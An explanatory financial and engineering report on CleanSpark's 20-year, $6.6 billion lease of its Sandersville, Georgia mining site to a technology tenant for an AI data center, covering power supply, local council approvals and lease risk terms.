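# CleanSpark's Sandersville, Georgia, data center campus and its 20-year, $6.6 billion lease

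## The deal in outline and the terms needed to read it

CleanSpark is a Nasdaq-listed American company that built its business on mining bitcoin. Miners run thousands of specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and they earn newly issued coins when they win. Mining needs a lot of cheap electricity. In July 2026 CleanSpark took one of the sites where it had secured that electricity, a campus in Sandersville, Georgia, and leased it to a large technology company for 20 years. It expects the lease to bring in about $6.6 billion in rent.

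CleanSpark is the landlord in this deal. It puts up the buildings and brings in the power, and the tenant installs its own computers. CleanSpark will not own the AI chips or sell computing time, and nothing it has announced gives it a share of what the tenant earns from the chips.

### From bitcoin mining to data centers

The change of business became public on October 20, 2025, when CleanSpark (2025) announced that it had hired Jeffrey Thomas to lead a new AI data center division. Thomas had run the data center program at Humain, a Saudi AI company. In the same announcement, CleanSpark's chief development officer, Scott Garrison, said the company had assessed all its sites for AI use and chosen Georgia for both conversion and expansion. Bloomberg Law's *CleanSpark Shares Surge After Bitcoin Miner Joins Pivot to AI* (2025) placed CleanSpark among several crypto miners that were already trying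 to use their power supplies and engineers for AI.

CleanSpark made the move while its mining business was doing well. On its results call of November 25, CleanSpark (2025) reported record revenue of $766 million for the year to September, a gross margin of 55% and a profit of about $365 million. It had also just raised $1.15 billion through notes convertible into shares, partly to buy more land and power. Matt Schultz, the chief executive, told analysts that the 250 MW site at Sandersville offered an "immediate opportunity to host a large-scale tenant". He also said that long-term tenants promised a better return for the risk than owning AI chips, at least to begin with, which explains why the deal took the form of a long lease.

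By February 2026 the chief financial officer, Gary Vecchiarelli, was describing CleanSpark as "no longer a single-track business". Mining would generate cash, and AI buildings would earn money from the company's power over the long run. The mining half of that plan then weakened. CleanSpark lost $987.1 million in the fiscal year to September 2026 (Baird, *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss*, 2026), and revenue fell 25% to $577 million (CoinLab, *CleanSpark posts $987M annual loss, may sell BTC above output*, 2026). In *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026), the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN attributed about two-thirds of the loss to a non-cash revaluation of the company's bitcoin, of which it still held 13,530 coins, worth $1.1 billion, at the end of September.

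This is somewhat concerning for the Sandersville project. Baird reports that the project is fully funded, so CleanSpark does not need a good year in mining to start building. But if construction cost more than planned, the company would need more money, and selling bitcoin is the obvious way to raise it. Vecchiarelli has already said that the company may sell more coins than it mines to pay for growth.

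### The announcement of July 14, 2026

CleanSpark (2026) announced the lease before the stock market opened on July 14. The main facts fit in a short table.

| Item | What CleanSpark announced |
|---|---|
| Place | Sandersville, Georgia |
| Power for the tenant's computers | 175 MW |
| Initial term | 20 years |
| Expected rent over the initial term | about $6.6 billion |
| Extension options | two, of five years each |
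| Expected rent with both extensions | about $11.6 billion |
| First delivery | expected in the fourth quarter of 2027 |

CleanSpark's shares rose more than 15% before the market opened, from the previous day's close of $12.36 to roughly $14.45, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026).

CleanSpark kept the tenant's name confidential, describing it only as a leading global technology company of high investment grade, which means a credit rating in the upper part of the range that rating agencies regard as low in default risk. Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* doesn't name the tenant either, but it says the law firm's client was an affiliate of CleanSpark, so the parent company may not be the party that signed. This is not unusual, because property owners often hold each building in a separate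 company, but a reader should ask which company owes what to whom.

The tenant also signed a letter of intent covering CleanSpark's whole Texas portfolio, 718 acres with up to 885 MW of secured and planned power, and got the exclusive right to negotiate for it. The letter is not a lease, and none of the $6.6 billion comes from Texas. The exclusive period has since expired, CFi.CN reported in November, but CleanSpark is still talking to several possible tenants for the Texas portfolio, including this one.

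### What a mine is good for, and what CleanSpark has to build

A company that wants to run AI computers at this scale could buy land and build on it, but getting the electricity is difficult. On its August 6 earnings call, CleanSpark (2026) argued that the industry is now held back by a shortage of "energized, grid-connected power at scale" on land big enough for a campus, rather than by chips or capital. Schultz has an interest in making this argument, since CleanSpark has such power and land to rent out, but other companies have acted on the same view. The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* lists Core Scientific, IREN, Cipher Mining, TeraWulf and Hut 8 as miners with similar strategies.

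The Sandersville site already receives power. CleanSpark has operated there since 2022, and in November 2025 the site was running about a fifth of the company's mining capacity. Earlier in 2026, CleanSpark bought an undeveloped 122-acre parcel near the mine.

The miner's relationship with the utility is harder to weigh. A mine can start buying power soon after the utility can supply it, because the buildings are simple. CleanSpark says it won 100 MW in Wyoming against a hyperscaler (one of the giant cloud computing companies) because the sellers wanted a customer immediately rather than in three years. Utilities also like that a mine can switch off when the grid is short of power. An AI tenant generally wants its computers to run without a break, so a site that switches from mining to AI tends to lose this flexibility. Schultz said the head of a utility in Dalton, Georgia, told CleanSpark's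 managers over lunch that about 120 hours a year cause the utility real problems. The utility head feared that a large, flexible mining load in the area would stop being flexible, and he asked CleanSpark to consider mixing AI with mining so that part of the load could still be switched off.

The Sandersville lease covers the entire campus, so that kind of mixture won't be possible there once the tenant has the power. CleanSpark says the site doesn't need it. Harry Sudock, the chief business officer, said in November 2025 that the power supply at Sandersville is not subject to forced curtailment, meaning orders to cut consumption when power is short. If he is right, the site suits AI better than many bitcoin mines do.

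Very little of the mine besides its power supply can be reused for the data center. Schultz put the cost of mining infrastructure at about $1 million per megawatt and the cost of an AI data center at closer to $10 million, if it follows the designs that the chip manufacturers require. For 175 MW, that is roughly $175 million for a mine and $1.75 billion for a data center. The money goes into mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems far more elaborate than a mine's, above all cooling, and into the buildings that house them. CleanSpark is building all of this on the new parcel, so the mine can keep earning until the cutover, the day when the site's power passes from the mining machines to the data center. CleanSpark (2026) reported that the company's whole fleet still produced 586 bitcoin in July. Because the data center is new construction, with the cost and delays that can bring, the industry's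 term "converting" a mine is a little misleading here.

### The terms

A handful of terms cause most of the confusion about deals like this one, and several seem to mean something more familiar.

*Critical IT load* is the power available to the tenant's computing equipment. *Gross capacity* is all the power the site can draw from the grid, including what cooling uses and what the electrical equipment loses. Sandersville has 175 MW of critical IT load and nearly 250 MW of gross capacity. CleanSpark estimates its costs at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion in total. Applying that rate to gross capacity by mistake would give $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The critical IT load figure can also change while gross capacity stays about the same. In November 2025, Schultz put Sandersville's critical IT load at 200 MW, with about the same gross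 capacity as now. Presumably the tenant's design or a more cautious allowance for cooling accounts for the difference.

Under a *triple-net lease*, the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. If the insurance premium on the buildings rises by $1 million, the tenant pays the increase and CleanSpark's rent stays the same. CleanSpark says the tenant's share here includes maintenance capital expenditure, the larger sums spent replacing cooling and electrical equipment as it wears out over the 20-year lease. "Triple-net" refers only to the costs of a working building, so it does not settle who pays if construction runs over budget.

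*Contracted revenue* is the landlord's estimate of all the rent due over the lease term, with no discount for time. A lease at $10 million a year for 20 years has a contracted revenue of $200 million, although the right to collect that rent is worth less than $200 million today. The $6.6 billion is the contracted revenue from CleanSpark's 20-year lease, not a purchase price or an upfront payment. It averages $330 million a year, but the rent rises by a set percentage each year (an annual escalator), so the early years should bring in less than that and the later years more. The $11.6 billion figure includes ten further years that the tenant may choose but has not promised, and CleanSpark lists these extensions among its uncertainties.

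*Net operating income* (NOI) is the rent minus the landlord's costs of running the property, before interest, depreciation, income tax and head-office costs. A landlord who collects $100 in rent and spends $5 on running the building has an NOI of $95, even if they then pay $60 in interest. CleanSpark expects its NOI at Sandersville to be nearly 100% of the rent, or about $330 million in an average year. This is plausible because the triple-net lease passes the running costs to the tenant. The high percentage is less impressive than it sounds, though, because it reflects that arrangement and excludes interest, which is likely to be the owner's largest expense on a project built mostly with borrowed money.

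A *data hall* is a room or building section full of computing equipment that the builder can complete and hand over separately, so a tenant may be using one hall while others are still being built. *Ready for service* (RFS) is the point at which a hall is finished, powered and fit for the tenant to use. The date in the table, the fourth quarter of 2027, is when CleanSpark expects the *first* hall to be ready for service. CleanSpark did not announce that all 175 MW would be running by then, or that the tenant would be paying full rent.

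### What to check, and in what order

CleanSpark's July announcement ends with the required list of ways the project could fall short of expectations. Lawyers write such lists to protect the company, but this one is specific enough to serve as a guide to the project's risks.

This report starts with the site, because the lease is worth little without it. The main questions are whether CleanSpark controls the land and whether the grid connection and power supply will support a data center as well as they have supported a bitcoin mine. The report then covers who pays for what under the lease, who bears each risk and who can leave. These terms matter because CleanSpark warned that missing its financing and construction milestones could have consequences including reduced rent or termination. The report also covers the tenant, because 20 years of rent depend on its ability to pay. That section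 discusses the tenant's credit, its identity, which the press has reported but CleanSpark has not confirmed, and how much its interest in Texas still matters.

With those three settled, we can ask what the rent is worth, year by year and in today's money, and how it compares with what other landlords get. To fund construction, CleanSpark (2026) proposed in September to offer $2.227 billion of senior secured notes, which are bonds backed by pledged assets. The lenders have first claim on the project's income, and the shareholders get what is left.

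This report covers the construction schedule last, after explaining what a delay would cost and who would pay for it. CleanSpark (2026) reported in its August results that it had ordered and prepaid all the long-lead items, equipment such as transformers and switchgear that a builder must order many months ahead. That removes one common cause of delay, but CleanSpark still depends on an outside contractor to assemble the equipment on time.

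## Checking the site: land, grid connection and power supply

Sandersville is a town of about 6,000 people in Washington County, central Georgia. The county is easily confused with the city of Washington, Georgia, farther north in Wilkes County, where CleanSpark has another site. That site has 86 MW of power and is not part of the lease, so CleanSpark's plans to enlarge it add nothing to the value of Sandersville.

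### From one acre to 248 MW

Bitcoin mining in Sandersville began on one acre of the town's industrial park. The mine took another ten acres in 2020, and CleanSpark arrived in 2022 and expanded further into the park. Jayson Johnston of the Development Authority of Washington County, a public body that sells industrial land, gave the city council this history on July 20, 2026, according to the minutes in the City of Sandersville's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026). CleanSpark bought the site from Mawson Infrastructure Group, another bitcoin miner, in a deal dated October 9, 2022, according to Data Center Map's *CleanSpark Sandersville*. Miners were struggling that year, and Schultz said in August 2026 that the previous owner had been going through political and economic hard times.

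CleanSpark says in *Sandersville, Georgia* that the operation it bought from Mawson had room to almost triple its capacity, and that it then built a 150 MW expansion. If that expansion almost tripled the capacity, Mawson's mine had a little over 75 MW and the enlarged one a little over 225 MW. The figure mentioned at the council in August 2026 was 248 MW.

The gap might come from a second, smaller mine. In June 2024, CleanSpark agreed to buy five more Georgia mines with a combined 60 MW (CleanSpark, 2024). Baxtel's *CleanSpark*, an entry in a data center directory, places one of them in Sandersville, in a building that CleanSpark does not own. If the 248 MW included that mine's share, CleanSpark would have to bring that power over from a different address, under a power agreement it took over from someone else. But the 250 MW figure was already in use before that purchase. Montalto (2023)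 used it in *In Sandersville, the Local Bitcoin Mine Is Expanding*, when he toured the construction site for the television station 13WMAZ in October 2023, and he reported that the expansion had its own substation. Most likely, the original site's supply was always about 250 MW and CleanSpark's "almost triple" was imprecise.

### The 122-acre parcel

On February 5, CleanSpark (2026) announced that it had acquired the 122-acre parcel in Industrial Park West where it is now building the data center. The seller was the Development Authority.

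The public record is slightly inconsistent about when the sale took place. According to the minutes of July 20, Johnston told the council that the authority "holds" the 122 acres, that CleanSpark had approached it to buy them, and that negotiations had started the year before. Four weeks later Kandice Hartley, the city manager, told a council member that CleanSpark had already bought the land. The clerk may have summarized Johnston loosely. On August 6, CleanSpark (2026) told analysts that site preparation had been going on for months, and a company would be unlikely to start that on land it didn't own.

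The deed would settle the date and show which CleanSpark company holds the title. The title holder matters because the party to the lease may be an affiliate and lenders will want the land as security. One name to search for is CSRE Properties Sandersville, LLC, the subsidiary CleanSpark used for its 2024 purchases.

Zoning looks like a small risk. The council voted on many zoning requests between June and early October 2026, mostly for houses. None came from CleanSpark, probably because the land was already in an industrial park.

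### Getting the power down the road

The substation, which steps the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use, is already built and energized. Sudock told analysts that this was critical to winning the tenant, though it reduces construction costs only slightly.

However, the substation serves the mine, and the new parcel is "a little bit down the road", as Sudock put it, so power has to be carried between them. Keenan Howard, the city attorney, told the council in August that CleanSpark would pay for all the new infrastructure, which suggests the city expects some to be built. The minutes give no route, voltage or completion date.

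In a three-phase circuit, the kind that utilities use, the current is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three. Carrying 248 MW at 25,000 volts, a common voltage for local lines, takes about 5,700 amperes. A typical local circuit carries around 600 amperes, so CleanSpark would need nine or ten of them side by side. At 115,000 volts, a common transmission voltage, the current falls to about 1,250 amperes, and one or two heavy lines would be enough. The new parcel would then need its own transformers to lower the voltage, in effect a second substation. Both designs are ordinary engineering, but the second would add large transformers to the list of items with long lead times.

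CleanSpark says it has prepaid for "all data center long lead items". That clearly covers equipment inside the data center, but it may not cover transformers and switchgear on the utility's side. An analyst could reasonably ask whether it does, and whether two independent lines will feed the new parcel. Data center operators usually want a second line, whereas a bitcoin mine can tolerate a single line that occasionally fails because it loses only the coins it would have earned during the outage.

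Building the link does not increase the site's power supply. Johnston told the council in July that there was no agreement for additional power, so the new buildings depend on power switched over from the bitcoin mine.

### Who sells the electricity

CleanSpark buys its power from the City of Sandersville's electric utility, and the lease determines who ultimately pays for that power. The city gets its supply from the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG), a public wholesaler that serves city-run utilities across the state.

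CleanSpark is a huge customer for such a small utility. Montalto reported that the whole town used 25 MW, about a tenth of the mine's supply. Because so much of the city's electricity business depends on CleanSpark, the city has a strong reason to keep the company happy. But if CleanSpark failed to pay for power it had used, the city would normally still owe its wholesaler for that power. Utilities in this position tend to ask for deposits or guarantees.

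MEAG Power (2026) reported that the energy it delivered in the 12 months to July 2026 was 58% nuclear, 20% gas, 9% coal, 4% hydro, 1% solar and 8% net purchases. Nuclear plants run around the clock, which suits a data center, and a tenant with climate targets would like the 63% share from non-emitting sources. These figures are averages for everything MEAG delivers, so they don't show which plants would serve one large customer in a heat wave.

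CleanSpark announced the lease on July 14, 2026, about five weeks before its utility approved a second amendment to the power supply contract. The amendment was on the council's agenda for June 15, but the minutes of that meeting record no vote on it. The council approved it on August 17, by three votes to two, after Hartley, Howard and two outside advisers had gone through it section by section.

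CleanSpark would probably have kept its 248 MW even if the amendment had been defeated, because the original contract already supplied the mine. But the discussion on August 17 was about the new parcel and its infrastructure, which suggests that CleanSpark needed the amendment to use the power there. CleanSpark was still waiting for this approval in July, when it listed "regulatory approvals and electrical power availability" among the project's risks. The vote has removed most of that risk, though the one-vote margin would still matter if CleanSpark ever needed a third amendment.

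The August 17 agenda lists CleanSpark, Inc., the parent company, as the customer. If an affiliate is the landlord, it will need its own right to the power, either by taking over the contract or through an agreement with the parent. This paperwork is routine, but a lender would want to see it.

The minutes don't include a price for the electricity or a formula for setting one. At full load, the tenant's equipment alone would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would cost about $15 million a year, excluding cooling. Vecchiarelli told analysts that CleanSpark's power price rose by a cent in the quarter to June 2026. The council received the amendment as Attachment H to its August 17 agenda, and that document is the place to look for the price, the contract's length and the conditions for ending it.

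### Firm or interruptible

A supplier must deliver *firm* power at all times, except in an emergency. *Interruptible* power usually costs less because the customer agrees to cut its use when the supplier asks. This arrangement suits a bitcoin mine much better than an AI tenant.

On October 5, 2026, the council unanimously approved an interruptible power agreement with CleanSpark. This appears to conflict with Sudock's earlier statement that the site's supply is not subject to forced curtailment.

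The agreement most likely covers the mine's last year or so of operation. Civic IQ's *MEAG Power Approves 12-Month Interruptible Power Contract* (2026), a summary from a company that tracks government contracts, describes a MEAG contract in Sandersville that runs from January 1 to December 31, 2026, then renews annually unless one side gives six months' notice. The summary is only a lead, because it does not identify the customer and it lists the agency as the town's housing authority, which is almost certainly a mistake. But if CleanSpark is the customer, contracts of this kind follow the calendar year, and an October vote would come early enough for 2027. The mine should still be running for most of that year.

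Sudock's statement could also be true under such a contract. Civic IQ says the agreement's purpose is to manage peak bulk power costs, and it mentions penalties as well as procedures. A wholesaler has to pay for enough generating capacity to cover the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a customer who cuts back in those hours saves it money. If the only consequence of refusing to cut back is a penalty, the tenant would presumably pay it, and the agreement would affect the power bill but not reliability.

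It would be much worse if the utility had the right to cut off part of the 248 MW. Schultz described such arrangements on the August call, though he was talking about new sites in general. He said a utility with new generation may first offer the power with 90 hours of curtailment a year, then make it firm once the plant has proved reliable. Ninety hours is about 1% of the year, while a data center that aims for 99.99% availability can be down for only about 53 minutes a year.

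Generators could fill the gap, but running the whole site for 90 hours would take up to 22,300 megawatt-hours, or about 1.6 million gallons of diesel at 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon. The operator would also need an air permit that allowed that much use. A tenant with a high credit rating and a choice of sites would be unlikely to sign for 20 years on those terms, which is another reason to think the agreement is for the mine. This is an inference, and a reader with access to the agreement's text, which went to the council as Attachment E on October 5, could check which load it covers and when it ends.

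### From 248 MW to 175 MW

The site has a gross capacity of 248 MW and a critical IT load of 175 MW, a ratio of about 1.42. The remaining 73 MW has to cover cooling, losses in transformers and backup batteries, and a reserve that keeps the site below its capacity limit, all at once on the worst day of the year.

Central Georgia is hot and humid in summer, and cooling equipment draws the most power on the hottest afternoons, so a generous allowance is sensible. Schultz's earlier figure of 200 MW implied a ratio of only about 1.24 and an allowance of 48 MW, which would have been tight.

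This ratio is easy to mistake for *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the industry's standard measure of efficiency. PUE is a data center's total energy use over a year divided by the energy its computers use in that year. It averages cool nights with hot afternoons and leaves out reserve capacity that the site never draws. A site with a capacity ratio of 1.42 should therefore have a PUE well below 1.42.

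Running at a constant 175 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, the equipment alone would use 1.53 million megawatt-hours, or about 1.5 terawatt-hours (TWh). If the PUE were 1.25, which is only an example, the whole site would use about 1.9 TWh. Treating 1.43 as the PUE would give 2.2 TWh, the same as if the site drew its full 250 MW every hour of the year. All of these are upper limits, because computers rarely run at full power all the time.

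According to MEAG's newsletter, cooling, lighting and other uses take between 40% and 70% of a data center's power. At those shares, 248 MW would leave only 74 MW to 149 MW for computing, less than CleanSpark's figure of 175 MW. To reach 175 MW, Sandersville has to keep all other uses under 30% of its power, even at the peak. MEAG's range probably describes older buildings, and designers of large new data centers routinely do better. CleanSpark's figure is plausible, but it depends on the cooling design working as planned in Georgia's August heat.

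### Water, taxes, jobs and local objections

Cooling affects both the town's water use and the campus's power supply. Johnston told the council that the data center would use a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same water past the equipment. Such systems usually consume little water, but some data centers that use them indoors still evaporate other water outdoors to get rid of the heat. The alternative is to blow air over dry coils, which saves water but takes more electricity on hot days, leaving less of the 73 MW for the computing equipment.

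Residents have reason to ask about water. In August the city's water director reported that a camera inspection had shown the screen of one municipal well to be 60% to 80% blocked, and at another meeting a resident complained that his water was brown. CleanSpark had nothing to do with either problem, but a large new user would strain a water system in that condition.

Johnston also said that CleanSpark was quieter than neighboring industries in a past noise test. That test measured the mine, which is air-cooled. The data center will have different cooling equipment on a different parcel, so the result is of little use for predicting how much noise its neighbors will hear.

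Johnston argued that selling the land to CleanSpark put it on the tax digest, the county's list of taxable property. How much the county will collect depends on whether local bodies grant a tax break. There is a weak sign that they might. The council's November 2 agenda included an agreement between the city, the county, the school district and the Development Authority, which would have to settle how to share any payments made in place of ordinary property tax. But the agenda does not state the agreement's subject, and the same meeting dealt with a state grant for a housing project, so the agreement may have nothing to do with CleanSpark.

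Mayor Jimmy Andrews supports the project. In CleanSpark's July announcement, he called the company "a pillar of the Sandersville community" and credited it with tax revenue and job market stability. The announcement includes no job figures. Data centers employ many people during construction and far fewer afterward, so tax revenue is probably the larger benefit to the town in the long run.

Others were less pleased, mostly because they heard about it so late. Two residents, Anne Boyd and Al Curry, had put data centers on the agenda for public comment on July 20, six days after CleanSpark announced the lease. Boyd gave the council a letter about transparency. She thanked Johnston for his presentation but said she wished the public had received the information earlier. Two other residents raised questions or concerns.

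The most specific objection came from council member Mayme Dennis, who voted against the contract amendment in August. She thought 122 acres was too much land because it would leave room for more data centers, and she wanted the amendment to limit the acreage. Keith Porterfield, an attorney advising on the amendment, answered that CleanSpark could not exceed the 248 MW it already had. This is a fairly good answer, since extra buildings are of little use without power, but a later council could agree to sell more power, and CleanSpark could in principle bypass the city's limit by generating its own on the site. Sudock said in August that the company was actively studying on-site generation, though he did not connect it with Sandersville.

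Deborah Brown, the other council member who opposed the amendment, proposed the interruptible power agreement in October, and Dennis joined the unanimous vote for it. Opposition on the council seems to be more about the project's size than about CleanSpark as a customer.

### Signs of a weak power claim

Developers of AI data centers often announce power capacity they don't yet have. By comparison with Sandersville, CleanSpark has 86 MW at its site in the city of Washington, Georgia, and hopes to add up to 500 MW more.

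| Warning sign | Sandersville lease | Planned growth in the city of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The power exists only as a request or a study | No: the supply already runs the mine | Yes: CleanSpark has submitted a line study |
| The developer holds only an option on the land | No: CleanSpark says it has bought the parcel | Yes: options on several hundred acres |
| The figure is an "up to" | No: a fixed ceiling of 248 MW | Yes: up to 500 MW |
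| The substation is away from the building site | Yes: the new parcel is down the road | No: the land adjoins the substation |
| The utility may interrupt the supply | Unclear: the council approved an interruptible agreement in October | Unclear |

Sandersville does well on the checks that projects most often fail. Getting a grid connection can take years, and CleanSpark has already been through that wait. A short stretch of new electrical infrastructure still has to be built, and it is unclear whether the contract terms allow the power supply to be interrupted. CleanSpark's July warnings mention both the power needed to complete the project and interruptions after it opens. A late power link would delay the first data hall even if the building work went well, while an interruptible supply would be a problem for as long as the tenant stayed.

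## Checking the lease: who pays, who bears each risk and who can leave

Under what Davis Polk calls a "development lease agreement", CleanSpark promises to build a data center and the tenant promises to rent it for 20 years. CleanSpark bears most of the risk until it hands over the building, and the tenant bears most of it afterward.

### Which terms are public

CleanSpark has disclosed the lease's length, triple-net structure, expected rent and extension options, and that the rent rises every year. Neither its July release nor its August earnings call includes the size of the annual rise, the milestone dates, the amount of any rent reduction, the deadline for extending the lease or the cure periods (the time a party has to fix a breach before the other side can act on it).

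Readers can look for these terms in CleanSpark's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A listed company normally has to report a major contract outside its ordinary business on a Form 8-K within four business days of signing, and to attach the contract to the periodic report for that quarter. CleanSpark signed in July, so a copy would normally be attached to its annual report for the year to September 2026. SEC rules let companies black out terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors, so even a filed copy may lack some of the dates and prices. The clauses on commencement, delay, casualty, assignment and surrender are the ones to read first.

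Where CleanSpark hasn't disclosed the lease's terms, the next best guide is what such leases usually say. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers who want to borrow against a lease, describes the terms that rating agencies reward. CleanSpark had good reason to ask for them, but a tenant with a high credit rating and a choice of sites can refuse some, so the actual lease may well be less favorable to the landlord.

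### What CleanSpark has to hand over

When an analyst asked on the August 6 call what CleanSpark has to deliver, Schultz described a "powered data center" and Sudock explained what that covers (CleanSpark, 2026). CleanSpark builds the shell, the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and the *gray space*, the rooms for equipment such as switchgear, batteries and pumps. The tenant is responsible for the *white space*, the rooms where its computers stand.

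CleanSpark also has to build the power link to the new parcel, but Sudock said the company won't maintain that link or the substation afterward. He did not say who will, though it could be the tenant or the city's utility. Who maintains them matters because a fault there could shut down the whole campus.

However, Schultz also said that CleanSpark had agreed, beyond the initial lease, to do some "TFO work", presumably tenant fit-out, which prepares the white space for the tenant's machines. Tenants often pay for fit-out separately, either in a lump sum or through extra rent. It is unclear whether the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt includes this work, or whether the $6.6 billion includes any payment for it.

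How much the landlord has to build can vary between triple-net leases. Milbank (2026), another law firm, describes a data center in Storey County, Nevada, with 200 MW of critical IT capacity and a long-term triple-net lease to an investment-grade tenant. Its owner sold $4.6 billion of notes to pay for part of the development. That is $23 million per megawatt, about twice CleanSpark's estimate of its own total cost per megawatt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Nevada project is "turnkey" and includes a new substation, and some of the money may go on interest and fees. Still, rents under triple-net leases are hard to compare without knowing what each landlord has to build.

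### Who pays for what

The middle column of this table gives CleanSpark's own statements. The right-hand column gives the usual position, which may differ from the Sandersville contract.

| Cost or risk | What CleanSpark has said | Usual position in a triple-net data center lease |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | Tenant | Tenant |
| Insurance | Tenant | Tenant, though the landlord may insure its own rent |
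| Maintenance | Tenant | Tenant |
| Replacement of worn-out plant | Tenant | Tenant in the strictest leases; in looser ones the landlord often keeps the roof and structure |
| Electricity | Tenant, by implication: all operating costs pass through | Tenant, either directly or by repaying the landlord |
| Construction overruns | CleanSpark, by implication: it is the developer and carries the project costs | Landlord, except for changes the tenant orders |
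| Power outages | No allocation given; CleanSpark lists interruptions among its risks | Varies: often no breach by the landlord, sometimes with a limited cut in rent |
| Damage by fire or storm | No allocation given; CleanSpark lists natural disasters among its risks | Insurance pays for repairs; the rent may stop or continue meanwhile |

The tenant is responsible for replacing equipment, which is worth a lot to CleanSpark. Chillers, pumps and backup batteries wear out well within 20 years, and if CleanSpark had to replace them, it would need to set aside part of the rent.

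The city's electricity customer is CleanSpark, Inc., so unless the tenant takes over the account, the city will bill CleanSpark and CleanSpark will bill the tenant. At an illustrative price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the tenant's computers would use about $6.4 million of electricity a month at full load, excluding cooling. CleanSpark would make no profit on the electricity, but it would have to pay the city even if the tenant paid late or disputed a bill. A deposit from the tenant, or a right to bill it in advance, would cover most of this risk.

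A construction overrun would hurt more. Exceeding CleanSpark's estimate by 10% would add $175 million to $210 million. Some leases for purpose-built property set the rent as a percentage of the final cost, so the tenant shares any overrun. CleanSpark has given a single figure for the rent but a range for the cost, which suggests that the rent is fixed and the owner would absorb an overrun.

The strictest triple-net leases make the tenant keep paying rent even if a fire leaves the building unusable, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation. Schultz's description of a "true triple net", after which CleanSpark can "basically walk away", suggests a lease of this kind, but people use the phrase loosely. Under a milder lease, the rent stops during repairs, and the tenant may be able to leave if the repairs take too long. A landlord can insure against lost rent, but such policies usually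 pay for a limited period, often a year or two.

### How a gross lease and a colocation contract differ

Under a *gross lease*, the tenant pays one rent and the landlord pays the running costs out of it. Under a *modified gross lease*, the two split those costs. Schultz told analysts that a landlord keeps 80% or 85% of the rent as NOI on a modified gross lease, against 100% at Sandersville. On his figures, CleanSpark would need $388 million to $413 million a year in rent under a modified gross lease to keep the same $330 million.

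The landlord's share of the rent can also shrink over time if costs rise faster than rent. For example, if a modified gross lease has $400 million of rent and leaves the landlord with $70 million of costs in the first year, the landlord keeps 82.5% of the rent. If rent then rises by 3% a year and costs by 5%, that share falls to about 75% by the twentieth year. At Sandersville, the tenant bears this risk for the costs CleanSpark has listed. According to Clifford Chance, when a lease leaves costs with the landlord, rating agencies require more income relative to debt payments and money held in reserve for maintenance, so the owner can borrow less.

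*Colocation* is closer to running a hotel. The operator typically rents racks, cages or rooms to many customers, runs the cooling and backup power, and promises a level of service. KBRA (2025), a credit rating agency, examined 26 data centers run by Flexential and found annualized revenue of $583.3 million and adjusted NOI of $292.4 million, about half. KBRA makes its own deductions, so Flexential might report a higher figure, and colocation revenue often includes electricity that the operator buys and resells. The lower margin doesn't make colocation a worse business, because the operator also charges for services that a triple-net landlord doesn't provide.

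A landlord that also runs its data centers has many more ways to fail its customers. QTS, a large data center landlord, runs its own buildings. In rating $3.25 billion of loans to the company, KBRA noted that facilities with its standard design had been available at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and that QTS had never broken a service promise badly enough to give a tenant the right to terminate. CleanSpark has no comparable record in running AI data centers, but it doesn't need one under a lease that leaves operations to the tenant. The tenant should bear the loss from operating mistakes, such as a technician shutting down the wrong pump.

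### Testing the "nearly 100%" claim

CleanSpark's claim that nearly all the rent will become NOI is sound if the lease allocates costs as the company says. The owner still has to administer the lease, pay accountants and lawyers, inspect the building and buy any insurance that protects only itself. If these costs came to $3 million a year, an invented but reasonable figure, they would equal less than 1% of the average annual rent.

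Construction defects could be a larger exception. If a badly installed pipe fails in the second year, the tenant will argue that CleanSpark should pay because the cause is poor building work, not maintenance. CleanSpark would normally claim on the contractor's warranty, but the warranty may have expired or the contractor may dispute the claim. A reader of the lease should check how long CleanSpark stays liable for defects after handover.

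The percentage may look lower in CleanSpark's accounts than in the announcement, even if nothing has gone wrong. US accounting rules generally require a landlord that pays a bill and is repaid by the tenant to record the bill as a cost and the repayment as revenue. Suppose CleanSpark collected $330 million in rent and another $90 million to cover electricity and other bills. It would report $420 million of revenue and $330 million of NOI, a margin of 79%. If the tenant paid those bills directly, CleanSpark's income would be the same, but its margin would be close to 100%.

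NOI excludes interest, which will be large. On September 18, CleanSpark (2026) announced that it had priced $2.276 billion of senior secured notes. Each percentage point of interest on the notes costs about $23 million a year, or 7% of the average NOI. The income left after interest also has to cover repayment of the debt.

A high margin also doesn't make the rent safer. If the tenant became entitled to a month without rent, CleanSpark would lose about $27.5 million of rent and almost the same amount of net operating income, but its margin would barely change.

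### Milestones, reduced rent and termination

CleanSpark warned in July that the consequences of missing financing and construction milestones could include *rent abatements* (reductions or rent-free periods) or termination. It also mentioned "all other covenants and conditions" in the lease, so it has made other promises that it could break.

The financing milestone is probably no longer a worry, since CleanSpark priced its notes about two months after announcing the lease, but construction still is. CleanSpark expects the first data hall in the fourth quarter of 2027, though the contract deadline may differ. Landlords usually try to negotiate some slack between the target date and the deadline, and the amount of slack at Sandersville would be a better guide to the risk than the target date.

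Leases of this kind tend to penalize a landlord's late delivery in stages. After the agreed date there may be a grace period, then a rent credit for each day of delay, and finally an outside date after which the tenant can terminate. Delays caused by the tenant or by events beyond either side's control (*force majeure*) normally push all these dates back. The definitions deserve a careful reading because leases may differ on whether a late transformer or a late power link from the city counts as force majeure or is the landlord's responsibility.

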